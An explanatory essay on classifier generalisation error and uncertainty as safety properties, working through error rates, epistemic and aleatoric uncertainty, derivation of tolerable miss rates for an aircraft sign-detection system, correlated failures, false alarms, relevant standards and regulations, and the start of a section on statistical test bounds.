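# Generalisation error and uncertainty in classifiers as safety properties

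## What generalisation error and uncertainty are, and why safety depends on both

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A hospital may use one to sort scans into "suspicious" and "normal", and a car maker may use one to tell pedestrians from lamp posts. Whether such a system is safe enough to use depends partly on its generalisation error and its predictive uncertainty. Generalisation error is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input drawn from the conditions of use. Predictive uncertainty is how uncertain the classifier's prediction is, or should be, for one particular input. Safety depends on both because generalisation error is an average, and a low average guarantees very little about any single prediction.

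The terms "generalisation error" and "uncertainty" come from statistics and machine learning. Safety engineers developed their own vocabulary for much the same concepts while working on shutdown systems and railway signals, so anyone who has to assess a classifier needs to be able to translate between the two vocabularies.

### A small example

A classifier might label each picture from a camera at a level crossing, where a road crosses a railway, as "obstructed" or "clear". Most modern classifiers do this by giving each class a score. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network classifier as a function from inputs to probabilities over the classes, followed by a step that picks the class with the largest probability. A picture that scores 0.97 for "clear" and 0.03 for "obstructed" is therefore labelled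 "clear". The 0.97 is the confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Like any other output of the network, this score may be wrong.

Engineers fit the network to training data, which are pictures that people have already labelled. They then try it on test data, labelled pictures that played no part in the training. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 pictures. A confusion matrix sets the true classes against the answers:

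| | Answer: "obstructed" | Answer: "clear" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly obstructed** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Truly clear** | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The simplest way to score this is zero-one loss, which assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The average loss here is 24/1,000, or 2.4%. Zero-one loss counts a missed lorry the same as a needless stop, so a train driver would care more about two other rates from the same table. The false negative rate, the share of real obstructions that the classifier misses, is 5/50, or 10%. The false positive rate, the share of clear pictures that it flags, is 19/950, or 2%.

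### From the test set to the conditions of use

In this test set one picture in twenty shows an obstruction. At a real crossing the figure might be one in a thousand. Engineers call the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use the operational profile, and generalisation error is the expected loss under that profile. Write Op(x) for the probability of meeting input x, h(x) for the classifier's answer and y(x) for the true class. Then

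G = Σ Op(x) · 1[h(x) ≠ y(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible inputs and the bracketed term equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the two rates from the test carry over to the real crossing, G = 0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.02, which is about 2.0%. At a crossing where one picture in five showed an obstruction, the same classifier would have an error of 3.6%. The number belongs to the classifier and its conditions of use together, and a supplier who quotes an error rate without a profile has left out half of it.

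Generalisation error is also different from training error, the share of wrong answers on the pictures that the network learned from. Training error is usually lower, because the network was fitted to those pictures. If training error is 0.4% here, the generalisation gap (generalisation error minus training error) is 1.6 percentage points. Some authors use "generalisation error" for the gap, which can mislead badly. A classifier that is wrong on 30% of both its training pictures and the pictures in use has a gap of zero, but it is too inaccurate to install.

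Zhao and colleagues link generalisation error to IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The bracketed term can only be 0 or 1, so its average under the operational profile is the probability that it equals 1. If each incoming picture is a demand and each wrong answer is a failure, then G is the probability that the system fails on a randomly selected demand. This is the standard's own reliability measure, the probability of failure on demand. It is also the share of failures in an endless run of independently selected demands, so an error of 2.0% means one failure in fifty demands on average.

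This holds for systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. For systems in continuous control, such as flight software, engineers normally count failures per unit of time, so comparing an error rate per input with their figures requires the number of inputs per hour. The identity also holds only if neither the classifier nor the profile changes.

At the real crossing, false alarms make up more than 99% of the 2.0% error. A classifier that answered "clear" to every picture would have an error of 0.1%, one-twentieth as high, but it would miss every obstruction. If the engineers define a demand as an obstruction on the track, rather than as any picture, the probability of failure on demand is the false negative rate, 10%. Zhao and colleagues limit their own reliability claim to misclassifications that have a safety impact. The equation is correct, but its result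 is meaningful for safety only once someone has decided which events count as demands and which errors count as failures.

### Where the error comes from

The formula above assumes that every input has one true class. Labels are often less tidy than that, and two people may label the same picture differently. If the true class of a given input can vary, G becomes the probability that the classifier's answer differs from a class drawn at random for that input, and it splits into three parts:

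G = (G − G_family) + (G_family − G_best) + G_best

Here G_best is the lowest error that any classifier could reach with these inputs, and G_family is the lowest error among the functions that the chosen network architecture can express. The split is useful because each part has a different remedy.

| Part | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimation error** (G − G_family) | How far the trained classifier falls short of the best in its family | More or better training data, better training |
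| **Approximation error** (G_family − G_best) | How far the best in the family falls short of the best possible | A different architecture |
| **Bayes error** (G_best) | What the best possible classifier still gets wrong | Nothing, unless the inputs change |

Fog gives a simple example of Bayes error. Suppose that of all the pictures with a certain grey smear on the track, 30% show a stalled car and 70% show nothing. Always answering "clear" gives the lowest possible error rate for these pictures, which is 30%. A million more foggy pictures would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't lower the error. Adding radar would lower it by giving the classifier new information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. They add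 that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data.

Suppose the 2.0% error at the crossing consists of 0.05 points of Bayes error, 0.02 of approximation error and 1.93 of estimation error. The Bayes error cannot exceed 0.1 points, since always answering "clear" gives an error of 0.1%. More or better training data can reduce the estimation error, but no change to the network can bring the total error below 0.05%. In practice nobody knows these figures, because G_best and G_family are both unknown. The split can help a team decide which source of error to investigate, but it is weak evidence in a safety argument unless the parts can be estimated. For large neural networks, Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect the approximation error to be close to zero, since such networks can express almost any function, and the estimation error to stay high wherever data are sparse.

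Hüllermeier and Waegeman's terms are easy to confuse with those in the table. They use "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about what the table calls estimation error, and "model uncertainty" for doubt about approximation error. A reader who moves between their survey and the safety literature has to check which error an author means.

### Two kinds of doubt about one input

Bayes error corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more data of the same kind does not remove. The other two parts correspond to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more or better data could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a coin flip, and epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about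 the word as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary. At the level crossing, uncertainty about the grey smear in the fog is aleatoric. Uncertainty about a wind-turbine blade that has fallen off a lorry is epistemic, because the blade looks like nothing in the training data.

A single probability does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. So does a coin about which nothing is known, if every possible bias is equally likely, because the biases average out. A score of 0.5 from the crossing's classifier could likewise mean that such pictures are evenly split between the two classes, or that training gave the classifier no information about them.

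More training data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although many textbooks define it as the part that more data will remove. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a case in which the inputs come from two regions. Every training example lies in the first region, where the labels are coin flips. In the second region, the label always equals one hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The uncertainty about the second region is epistemic because it comes entirely from not knowing this bit. One example from that region would remove it, but no number of examples from the first region would reduce it.

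The construction is extreme, but Young also shows that the effect fades gradually as the two regions mix. If the rare region supplies a fraction η of the data, a sample of n examples achieves almost nothing until n is near 1/η. Suppose snow at night accounts for one picture in 100,000 at the crossing. A training set of 10,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing no such picture, and doubling the set only lowers that to 82%. Photographing the crossing on a snowy night would help far more. A safety assessor therefore needs to know which data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, because more of the same data often reduces it very little.

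Researchers still disagree about how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the distinction, considers a learner that has narrowed the possible models down to two, each certain of a different answer. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models remaining. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for many more than two concepts. The distinction can still be useful for safety work, but a supplier who reports "low epistemic uncertainty" should state which definition they used to measure it.

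### Why a low average is not enough

Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability. A classifier's average error can likewise hide poor reliability in particular conditions. Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows snow at night, and the classifier gets half of these pictures wrong. These mistakes add 0.05 percentage points to the overall error, too little to notice, and a test set of 1,000 pictures would contain, on average, only one picture that could reveal the problem.

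That would be tolerable if the scores fell to about 0.5 on such pictures, because the system could then stop the train or call an operator. A score of 0.97 would be dangerous. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, mislabelled with high confidence, one as "typewriter keyboard" (83%) and the other as "stone wall" (88%). Two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

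*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) explains how a classifier can be confident about an input unlike its training data. A classifier reports low confidence near its decision boundary, the surface in input space where its answer changes from one class to another. This works well enough where training data are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes really overlap. Where there are no training data, the boundary's position depends on the model's built-in assumptions, so distance from it is very weak evidence that the answer is right. A picture unlike anything in the training data can happen to fall far from the boundary and receive a high confidence score.

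Long experience without accidents does not rule this out either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the death of a driver in a self-driving car, the first after 130 million miles of testing. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, attribute the accident to extremely rare circumstances.

### Safety as less risk and less uncertainty

Engineers dealt with this problem long before machine learning. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and found that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of them easier to understand. The safety margin is perhaps the clearest example. A builder makes a beam stronger than the calculated load requires, in order to guard against loads that the calculation left out.

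Varshney and Alemzadeh take their definition of safety from this line of work. For any kind of system, safety is the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a badly compressed video is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. Uncertainty means that those probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

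Other definitions of safety don't treat uncertainty separately. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, combines the frequency and severity of harm into a safety risk, and defines a system as safe when that risk is below what society will tolerate. Uncertainty still matters under this definition because the frequency of harm has to be estimated.

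Varshney argues that machine learning, as usually practised, addresses only risk. Training searches for the function with the lowest average loss on a sample. Theory shows that this average approaches the true expected loss as the sample grows, provided that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. Varshney then lists problems the theory does not address. The sample may come from the wrong distribution, and nobody may be able to find out what the right one is. Even a sample from the right distribution may have no examples in large regions where inputs are rare, so the model's answers there depend only on its assumptions. The loss function is also an abstract measure of error, whereas the consequences of a mistake for people may be trivial for one input and fatal for another.

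Varshney adds that a system in use meets a finite number of cases, so its observed error rate may be much higher than its true error rate. A classifier with a true error rate of 2% that sees only twenty patients has a 33% chance of making at least one mistake, and about a 6% chance of making two or more, which is a realised error rate of 10% or higher. But these probabilities follow directly from the 2%, so by Varshney's definitions this looks more like risk than uncertainty. The argument for uncertainty therefore depends on the other two problems, that the training data may come from the wrong distribution and may leave some regions empty.

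Some decision theorists reject the distinction between uncertainty that more information can reduce and uncertainty that it can't, since they think a probability can express both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede part of this. If a system has to answer at once, the source of its doubt may make no difference to the best answer. Often, though, the system can decline to answer, wait, or gather more information. The source then matters a great deal, because more information can resolve doubt about what the Swahili word "kichwa" means but not about how a coin will land.

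The importance of the second half of the definition depends on the application. Varshney contrasts medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing with choosing a news story for a web portal. Errors on the portal do little harm, and its operators can test on millions of clicks, so minimising average loss is enough. A diagnostic system may make only a few predictions, each with serious consequences, on patients who may not resemble those in the training data.

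Epistemic uncertainty can also concern the assessor's knowledge of the classifier, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the classifier's output for a single picture. Zhao and colleagues use the probability of failure on demand to describe chance in the world, and treat separately an assessor's doubt about whether a claim such as "below 1 in 10,000" is true. More test pictures may make the assessor surer of the error rate without making the classifier any better on a snowy night.

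### Two meanings of "safety property"

Researchers in machine learning safety often count generalisation and uncertainty among a model's safety properties, which are roughly features that can cause harm when they are poor. Huang, Jin and Ruan titled one part of their textbook *Machine Learning Safety* "Safety Properties", and in their chapter *Safety and Security Properties* (2023) they warn that risks may arise at any stage of a model's life, even when its test results are excellent. Huang's lecture slides in *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety* list generalisation and uncertainty first among known threats, followed by robustness, data poisoning (tampering with the training data), backdoors (hidden triggers that change the output) and several attacks that steal the model or its data.

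In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, "safety property" has a stricter meaning. It is a claim that a certain bad thing never happens in any run of the system, so a single counterexample refutes it. Robustness is a safety property in this sense. Zhao and colleagues define it as the requirement that the classifier's answer stays the same for every change to an input up to a given size, so one change within that size that turns "obstructed" into "clear" is enough to show that the classifier isn't robust.

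A claim about generalisation error, by contrast, can't be refuted by a single mistake or proved by any finite run of correct answers. For example, "the error is at most 3% under this profile" is compatible with the 24 mistakes in the test set and with thousands more in service. The evidence for such a claim is always statistical and comes with a confidence level.

Some researchers connect the two meanings. Huang writes specifications in the "always" form used in verification, but builds them from statements about probabilities, so a requirement can be that some probability stays within a bound at all times. Zhao and colleagues use robustness proofs as partial evidence for a bound on the error rate. A supplier who states that a classifier "satisfies its safety property" could still mean either. The level-crossing camera, with its 2% error, might break the absolute requirement on its first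 day and still meet the statistical one for years.

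## Setting the error rate the system can tolerate

An error rate of 2% means little for safety until someone has decided how much error would be too much. That limit depends on the harm a mistake could cause and on whatever else could keep the mistake from leading to an accident, so it can't come from the classifier. Aviation engineers have long set such limits for hardware by deciding how often they can accept a harmful event and dividing that allowance among the parts that could cause it. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai (2025) extends the method to a neural network, using a system that warns pilots about airport signs as the example.

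### From a harmful event to a limit per image

The aircraft in Pai's example has a forward-facing camera. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks each image for a "No Entry" sign, which marks an area closed to aircraft. If the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The equipment can also brake the aircraft, but Pai leaves that function out.

The derivation starts with how severe a failure would be. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the alert is only extra protection, and the safety assessment rates its failure as minor. US aviation guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers then divide this allowance using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to the component failures that could cause it. They allow a missed sign on 4 in 10,000 flights. The assessment assumes two signs per flight, so Pai halves the figure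 to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

The network doesn't have to find the sign in every image. The system collects 12 images and confirms a sign if the network has found one in at least 6 of them, so it fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let p be the miss rate per image, which is the false negative rate from the confusion matrix. If the misses are independent of each other, their number follows a binomial distribution, and

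P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. At p = 0.1 the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The other five terms add about 0.000003, for a total of 0.00005, a quarter of the allowance. Raising p until the sum reaches 0.0002 gives p ≈ 0.124, the highest miss rate per image that the system can tolerate. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves a margin for error in estimating the rate from test images.

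The voting rule turns a limit of 2 in 10,000 on the system's error rate into a limit of about 1 in 8 on the classifier's miss rate. The classifier's limit is sensitive to this rule. It would fall to about 0.08 if the system needed seven detections to confirm a sign, and rise to about 0.17 if five were enough.

Another requirement in Pai's list is harder to defend. It caps the share of misses in any set of 12 images at 0.187, which is one standard deviation above the average share. But a network with a miss rate of 0.1, which comfortably meets the system's objective, would still break this cap on about 11% of approaches by missing three or more of the 12 images.

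The rating of "minor" assumes that the pilot is looking out of the window. If crews came to rely on the alert, a missed sign would be more serious, and all the numbers derived from that rating would have to change. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the limit as one failure in a billion hours for flight control, where a failure can destroy the aircraft.

### When the images fail together

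If engineers applied Pai's sum to that stricter limit, with one sign per hour, a network that missed the sign in one image out of fifty would appear to satisfy it, because at p = 0.02 the binomial formula gives slightly less than one in a billion. That result is not credible, since the formula multiplies small probabilities together seven times, which is valid only if the misses are independent.

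The images in Pai's example are far from independent. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, and the pilot needs three seconds to react before braking, which leaves only about 1.2 seconds for the 12 images. If low sun is shining into the lens in one image, it probably is in all of them. The network is also deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, and it will usually give the same answer for nearly identical ones.

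In the extreme case, the network either finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. Voting then does not reduce the error, and the failure probability equals the miss rate per image. At p = 0.1 the system would miss one sign in ten, a failure rate 500 times the objective and about 2,000 times the binomial figure.

A less extreme case is almost as bad. Suppose glare hides the sign completely on one approach in 100, and on the other 99 the network misses the sign in each image independently, with probability about 0.091. The average miss rate per image is still 0.1, so the network meets Pai's requirement, but the system fails on at least 1% of approaches, which is 50 times the objective.

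The failure probability has an upper bound whether or not misses are independent. A miss rate of 0.1 means 1.2 misses per approach on average. Every failed approach has at least seven misses, so at most 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches can fail.

| How the misses occur (average miss rate 0.1 in each case) | Probability that the system misses the sign |
|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00005 |
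| Sign hidden on 1 approach in 100, independent misses otherwise | 0.01 |
| All 12 images together | 0.1 |
| Worst possible pattern | 0.17 |
| **Objective** | **0.0002** |

To guarantee the objective under the worst pattern of misses, the network could miss the sign in no more than about one image in 8,600. The tolerable rate therefore lies between 1 in 8 and 1 in 8,600, depending on how strongly the misses cluster. Only data from real approaches can narrow this range.

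Pai concedes that the images form a correlated time series, so the binomial model's condition of independent trials "is not met". He replies that the model is for setting requirements, not verifying them. Engineers must test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences, and one of the requirements is the original objective that the system miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. A network whose misses cluster would fail that test even if its average miss rate per image were low.

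This is a fair defence of the requirements as a whole, but it means the figure of 0.1 has much less authority than it seems to. A supplier who shows only that the network misses fewer than 10% of test images has shown very little about the system. The supplier needs to show the failure rate over whole approaches. Each approach then counts as one trial, however many images it contains, which makes testing far more expensive.

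Pai also argues that requirements based on random misses describe the worst tolerable case, because random misses lie between the behaviour of a perfect network and that of one that always fails. This doesn't follow once the average miss rate is fixed. Among networks that miss 10% of images, the dangerous ones miss several images in a row, but the binomial model treats every network's misses as scattered.

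An assessor can reduce the problem by asking the team to break the objective down by condition. If low sun occurs on 1% of approaches, the failure rate on those approaches must stay below 2%, even if the system never fails in any other light. The team can test that figure directly. The breakdown also shows where a second sensor, or a rule against relying on the alert at sunset, would help more than a better network.

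### Whether software can have a failure probability

The calculation so far has treated the network as something that fails at random, like a valve. Many safety engineers object to this because identical valves wear out at different times, while software doesn't wear out at all. If software gives the wrong answer for some input, it would have given the same answer on the day it was installed, and so would every copy.

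According to the concept paper on machine learning that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in March 2024, conventional aviation safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure, and engineers do not quantify the reliability of software as such. Instead, they give each piece of software a development assurance level from A to E, which determines how rigorous its development must be. The more severe the consequences of a failure, the more reviews, tests and traceable requirements the software needs. The fault tree therefore includes failure probabilities for the processors but not for the code that runs on them.

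Under the same concept paper, however, performance metrics for machine learning should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode where a safety assessment needs numbers. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a mailing list for safety specialists, Pai (2023) reported that the committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning was split over whether a model has a failure rate at all. He thought that EASA had contradicted its own position on software. In a footnote to the concept paper, EASA acknowledges that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

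A presentation by the joint *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) working group of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, shows how hard it is to keep to one view of correctness. It classes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but on the same slide it equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. A network that misses 10% of images isn't correct in the programmer's sense. It can qualify only if "correct" means meeting a requirement that already allows for mistakes.

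Pai's 2025 paper resolves the apparent contradiction by attributing the randomness to the inputs. The network is a fixed function, but nobody knows which image will come next, so its generalisation error can serve as a probability of failure, as Zhao and colleagues also held. The argument is mathematically sound, but it isn't specific to neural networks and would also give a failure probability to any ordinary program with a bug.

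The remaining objection is practical. The failure probability changes when the aircraft moves to an airport with older signs or lower winter sun, even if the software does not. A valve's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but engineers have decades of records for valves. For a new classifier, they usually have only a test set and a judgement about how closely it matches the conditions of use. Peter Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial for ordinary programs too, and that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyse, as is usual for trained networks.

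The objection also matters for redundancy. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands may fail together only once in a million, if their failures are independent. Two copies of one network will fail on the same images, so the second copy adds no protection. Two different networks trained on the same pictures may also fail on many of the same images. The EASA concept paper warns applicants about this and suggests checking that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

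A failure probability is a reasonable way to state a target for a classifier, provided the target names the operational profile. Multiplying that probability with others in a fault tree also requires an argument that the failures are independent, and for classifiers that argument is often weak.

### Why misses and false alarms need separate limits

Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present. He leaves false alarms to future work and says that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. This is because, under the voting rule, a lower threshold for confirming a sign lets the system tolerate more misses but also makes it easier for mistaken detections to add up to a false alert. Suppose the network wrongly sees a sign in 10% of images that don't contain one, and suppose, generously, that these errors are independent.

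| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Probability of a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.0043 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.0005 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.00005 |

Each extra detection required cuts false alerts by a factor of about ten but lowers the miss rate the system can tolerate. A team that had a limit only for misses would choose the first row. The miss rate would not show that the crew might then receive a false alert about once in 230 sets of images.

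The two errors also lead to different accidents. Pai's revised fault tree has one branch for missing alerts and another for unwanted ones. The 2024 study he builds on listed only unwanted alerts as a malfunction and treated a missing alert as if the equipment had stopped working. Pai points out that an alert can be missing while all the equipment is running normally. Giving a classifier a single error figure encourages this kind of oversight. *AI Safety* (2025), a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum, likewise connects a two-class classifier's performance metrics to its failure mode, so that engineers can derive limits on the metrics from the safety assessment.

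For rare events, the limit on false alarms is usually the harder of the two to meet. Imagine that a camera system looks for guns in a million images, of which 10 show a gun. It detects 99% of the guns and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the other images. Write π for the share of images with a gun, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

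πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

About 99 alarms in 100 are false, and this would still be true if the system detected every gun. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A supplier can't work out how likely an alarm is to be real without knowing the base rate, which is the share of inputs that belong to the dangerous class.

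The limit on false alarms should be based on the number of alarms that people can handle. For example, if a group of schools has 100 cameras that each supply one image per second for eight hours a day, the system processes 2.88 million images a day, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 2,880 false detections daily. If the schools could handle one false alarm a week, the rate would have to be about 7 in 100 million. Counting images overstates the burden somewhat, since one umbrella may trigger a false detection in fifty images in a row. It makes more sense to set the limit in alarms per week and let engineers calculate the rate per image from that.

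Putting a price on each kind of error and limiting the total cost works for spam filters. For a gun detector, it would let a large reduction in false alarms offset a missed gun, or the reverse, and whether that trade was acceptable would depend on a price that few people would want to defend in public. False alarms can also raise the miss rate of the whole system without changing the classifier's own miss rate, because staff who have dismissed hundreds of them may be slower to act on a real alarm.

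Camera software from a company called Omnilert has both missed a gun and raised a false alarm in United States schools. In January 2025 a 17-year-old student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. NBC News reported that the software had not detected his gun, and the school district blamed his position relative to the cameras. In October 2025 the software mistook a 16-year-old's crisp packet for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and armed police handcuffed and searched him, BBC News reported. The district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal had not noticed the cancellation and passed the report on.

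Two incidents can't establish a rate for either error, but they show that the unit of counting matters. A supplier might measure the miss rate on images in which a gun is clearly visible, which leaves out any gun that no camera could see well. For the people in the cafeteria, the demand on the system was a gun in the building, whether or not a camera could see it well. The Baltimore case also shows that a human check can fail, so it belongs in the fault tree next to the classifier, with its own failure rate.

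### What standards and laws ask for

Few of the rules that apply to classifiers set a numerical limit on failures. The main exception is IEC 61508, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each with a band of tolerable failure probabilities. For functions needed no more than once a year, the bands limit the probability of failure on demand. For functions in frequent or continuous use, they limit dangerous failures per hour.

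| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

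The level-crossing classifier, which misses 10% of obstructions, would not reach even the weakest band if it were the only protection against a rare hazard. But the bands apply to a complete safety function, and a classifier is usually only one part of it. The bands also don't settle the argument about software, because the standard prescribes development techniques for the software at each level and doesn't require developers to measure its failure rate. ISO and IEC published separate guidance on AI and functional safety in 2024, technical report TR 5469. Ladkin stresses that the report imposes no requirements, although courts may still treat it as a sign of what the profession considers good practice.

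In aviation, the safety assessment guidance in EASA's concept paper sets out a procedure but no limit on error. Applicants choose metrics that relate to the hazard, translate them into failure probabilities, and add a margin for the generalisation gap. They then work out how later processing, such as a voting rule, changes the result, and look for regions of the operating conditions where errors are unusually frequent. The last step is valuable because the error figures are averages, as the paper warns. EASA also decided that it would initially accept no machine-learning components at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B. In effect, it has excluded classifiers from the most dangerous functions for now rather than specify an error rate they would have to meet.

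That paper is guidance, not law. EASA's first regulatory text on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, dates from November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in its overview for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the agency as saying that a second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. A further version of the concept paper, which adds more autonomous systems and other AI techniques, was open for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026).

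The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE takes a similar approach. It covers only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to assurance level C. Performance requirements come from the system around the model, so the tolerable error rate for a particular classifier would come from a derivation like Pai's. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

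For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 sets out how carmakers should derive safety requirements for AI and gather evidence for them, but leaves them to justify the acceptable error rate for each function. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has a lower status than a full ISO standard.

The EU AI Act applies across sectors. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't define that level with a number. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They don't yet have to comply, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,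 National Law Review, 2026). For aircraft, the Act instead works through aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the chapter that contains Article 15.

| Document | Sets a number for tolerable failure? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes, for complete safety functions | Current edition cited by Ladkin dates from 2010 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | No | Guidance since March 2024; Issue 03 proposed in June 2026 |
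| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Leaves it to the safety assessment | Still a proposal in September 2026 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Leaves it to system requirements | Draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Published in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Levy and Perl argue that the AI Act and the leading US framework share a serious gap, because both call on developers to show that risk is acceptable but neither defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose that a public authority set a failure probability and a range of inputs for each kind of system, and that a statistical test then be used to determine whether the system passes. Having the authority set the probability has a clear advantage, since the choice is about how much harm people should bear and a supplier has an interest in the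 answer.

Their test is less convincing as a measure of generalisation error. It makes small random changes to known inputs and estimates how often the answer becomes wrong. A network could pass easily and still misread every sign in low sun if none of the known inputs showed low sun. A law also could not sensibly set one error rate for every classifier, since the tolerable miss rate in Pai's example doubles if the system needs five detections instead of seven. A regulator could instead require a derivation of the error rate that states the harmful event, the assumed base rate, the other layers of protection, and the separate limits for misses and false alarms. Article 15 currently requires only the final accuracy figure.

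## Estimating the error from test data

An assessor checks whether a classifier meets a target, such as Pai's limit of one missed sign in ten images, by running the classifier on labelled inputs and counting the mistakes. The count depends partly on luck, so a safety argument needs both the observed error rate and an upper bound on the true rate. The procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the classifier, including its thresholds, its image processing and any voting rule. Retraining can change the answer to any input, so a retrained network needs a new test.
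2. Draw fresh inputs at random from the operational profile and have people label them. Neither these inputs nor near-copies of them may have played any part in training.
3. Run the classifier and count the errors, as the requirement defines them. If the requirement concerns whole approaches to a sign, one approach is one test.
4. Report an upper bound on the error rate, with its confidence level and the profile it applies to.

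Testers often search for images that the classifier is likely to get wrong. This helps to improve the classifier, but the error rate on those images is not an estimate of the error rate in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call this debug testing and distinguish it from assessment testing, which does estimate the error rate in use. Only assessment testing supports the bounds below.

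### Two upper bounds

Let G be the true error rate and k the number of errors in n tests. If the tests are i.i.d., k follows a binomial distribution. For any value of G, the binomial formula gives the probability of seeing k errors or fewer, and this probability falls as G rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U is the value at which it reaches 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = k

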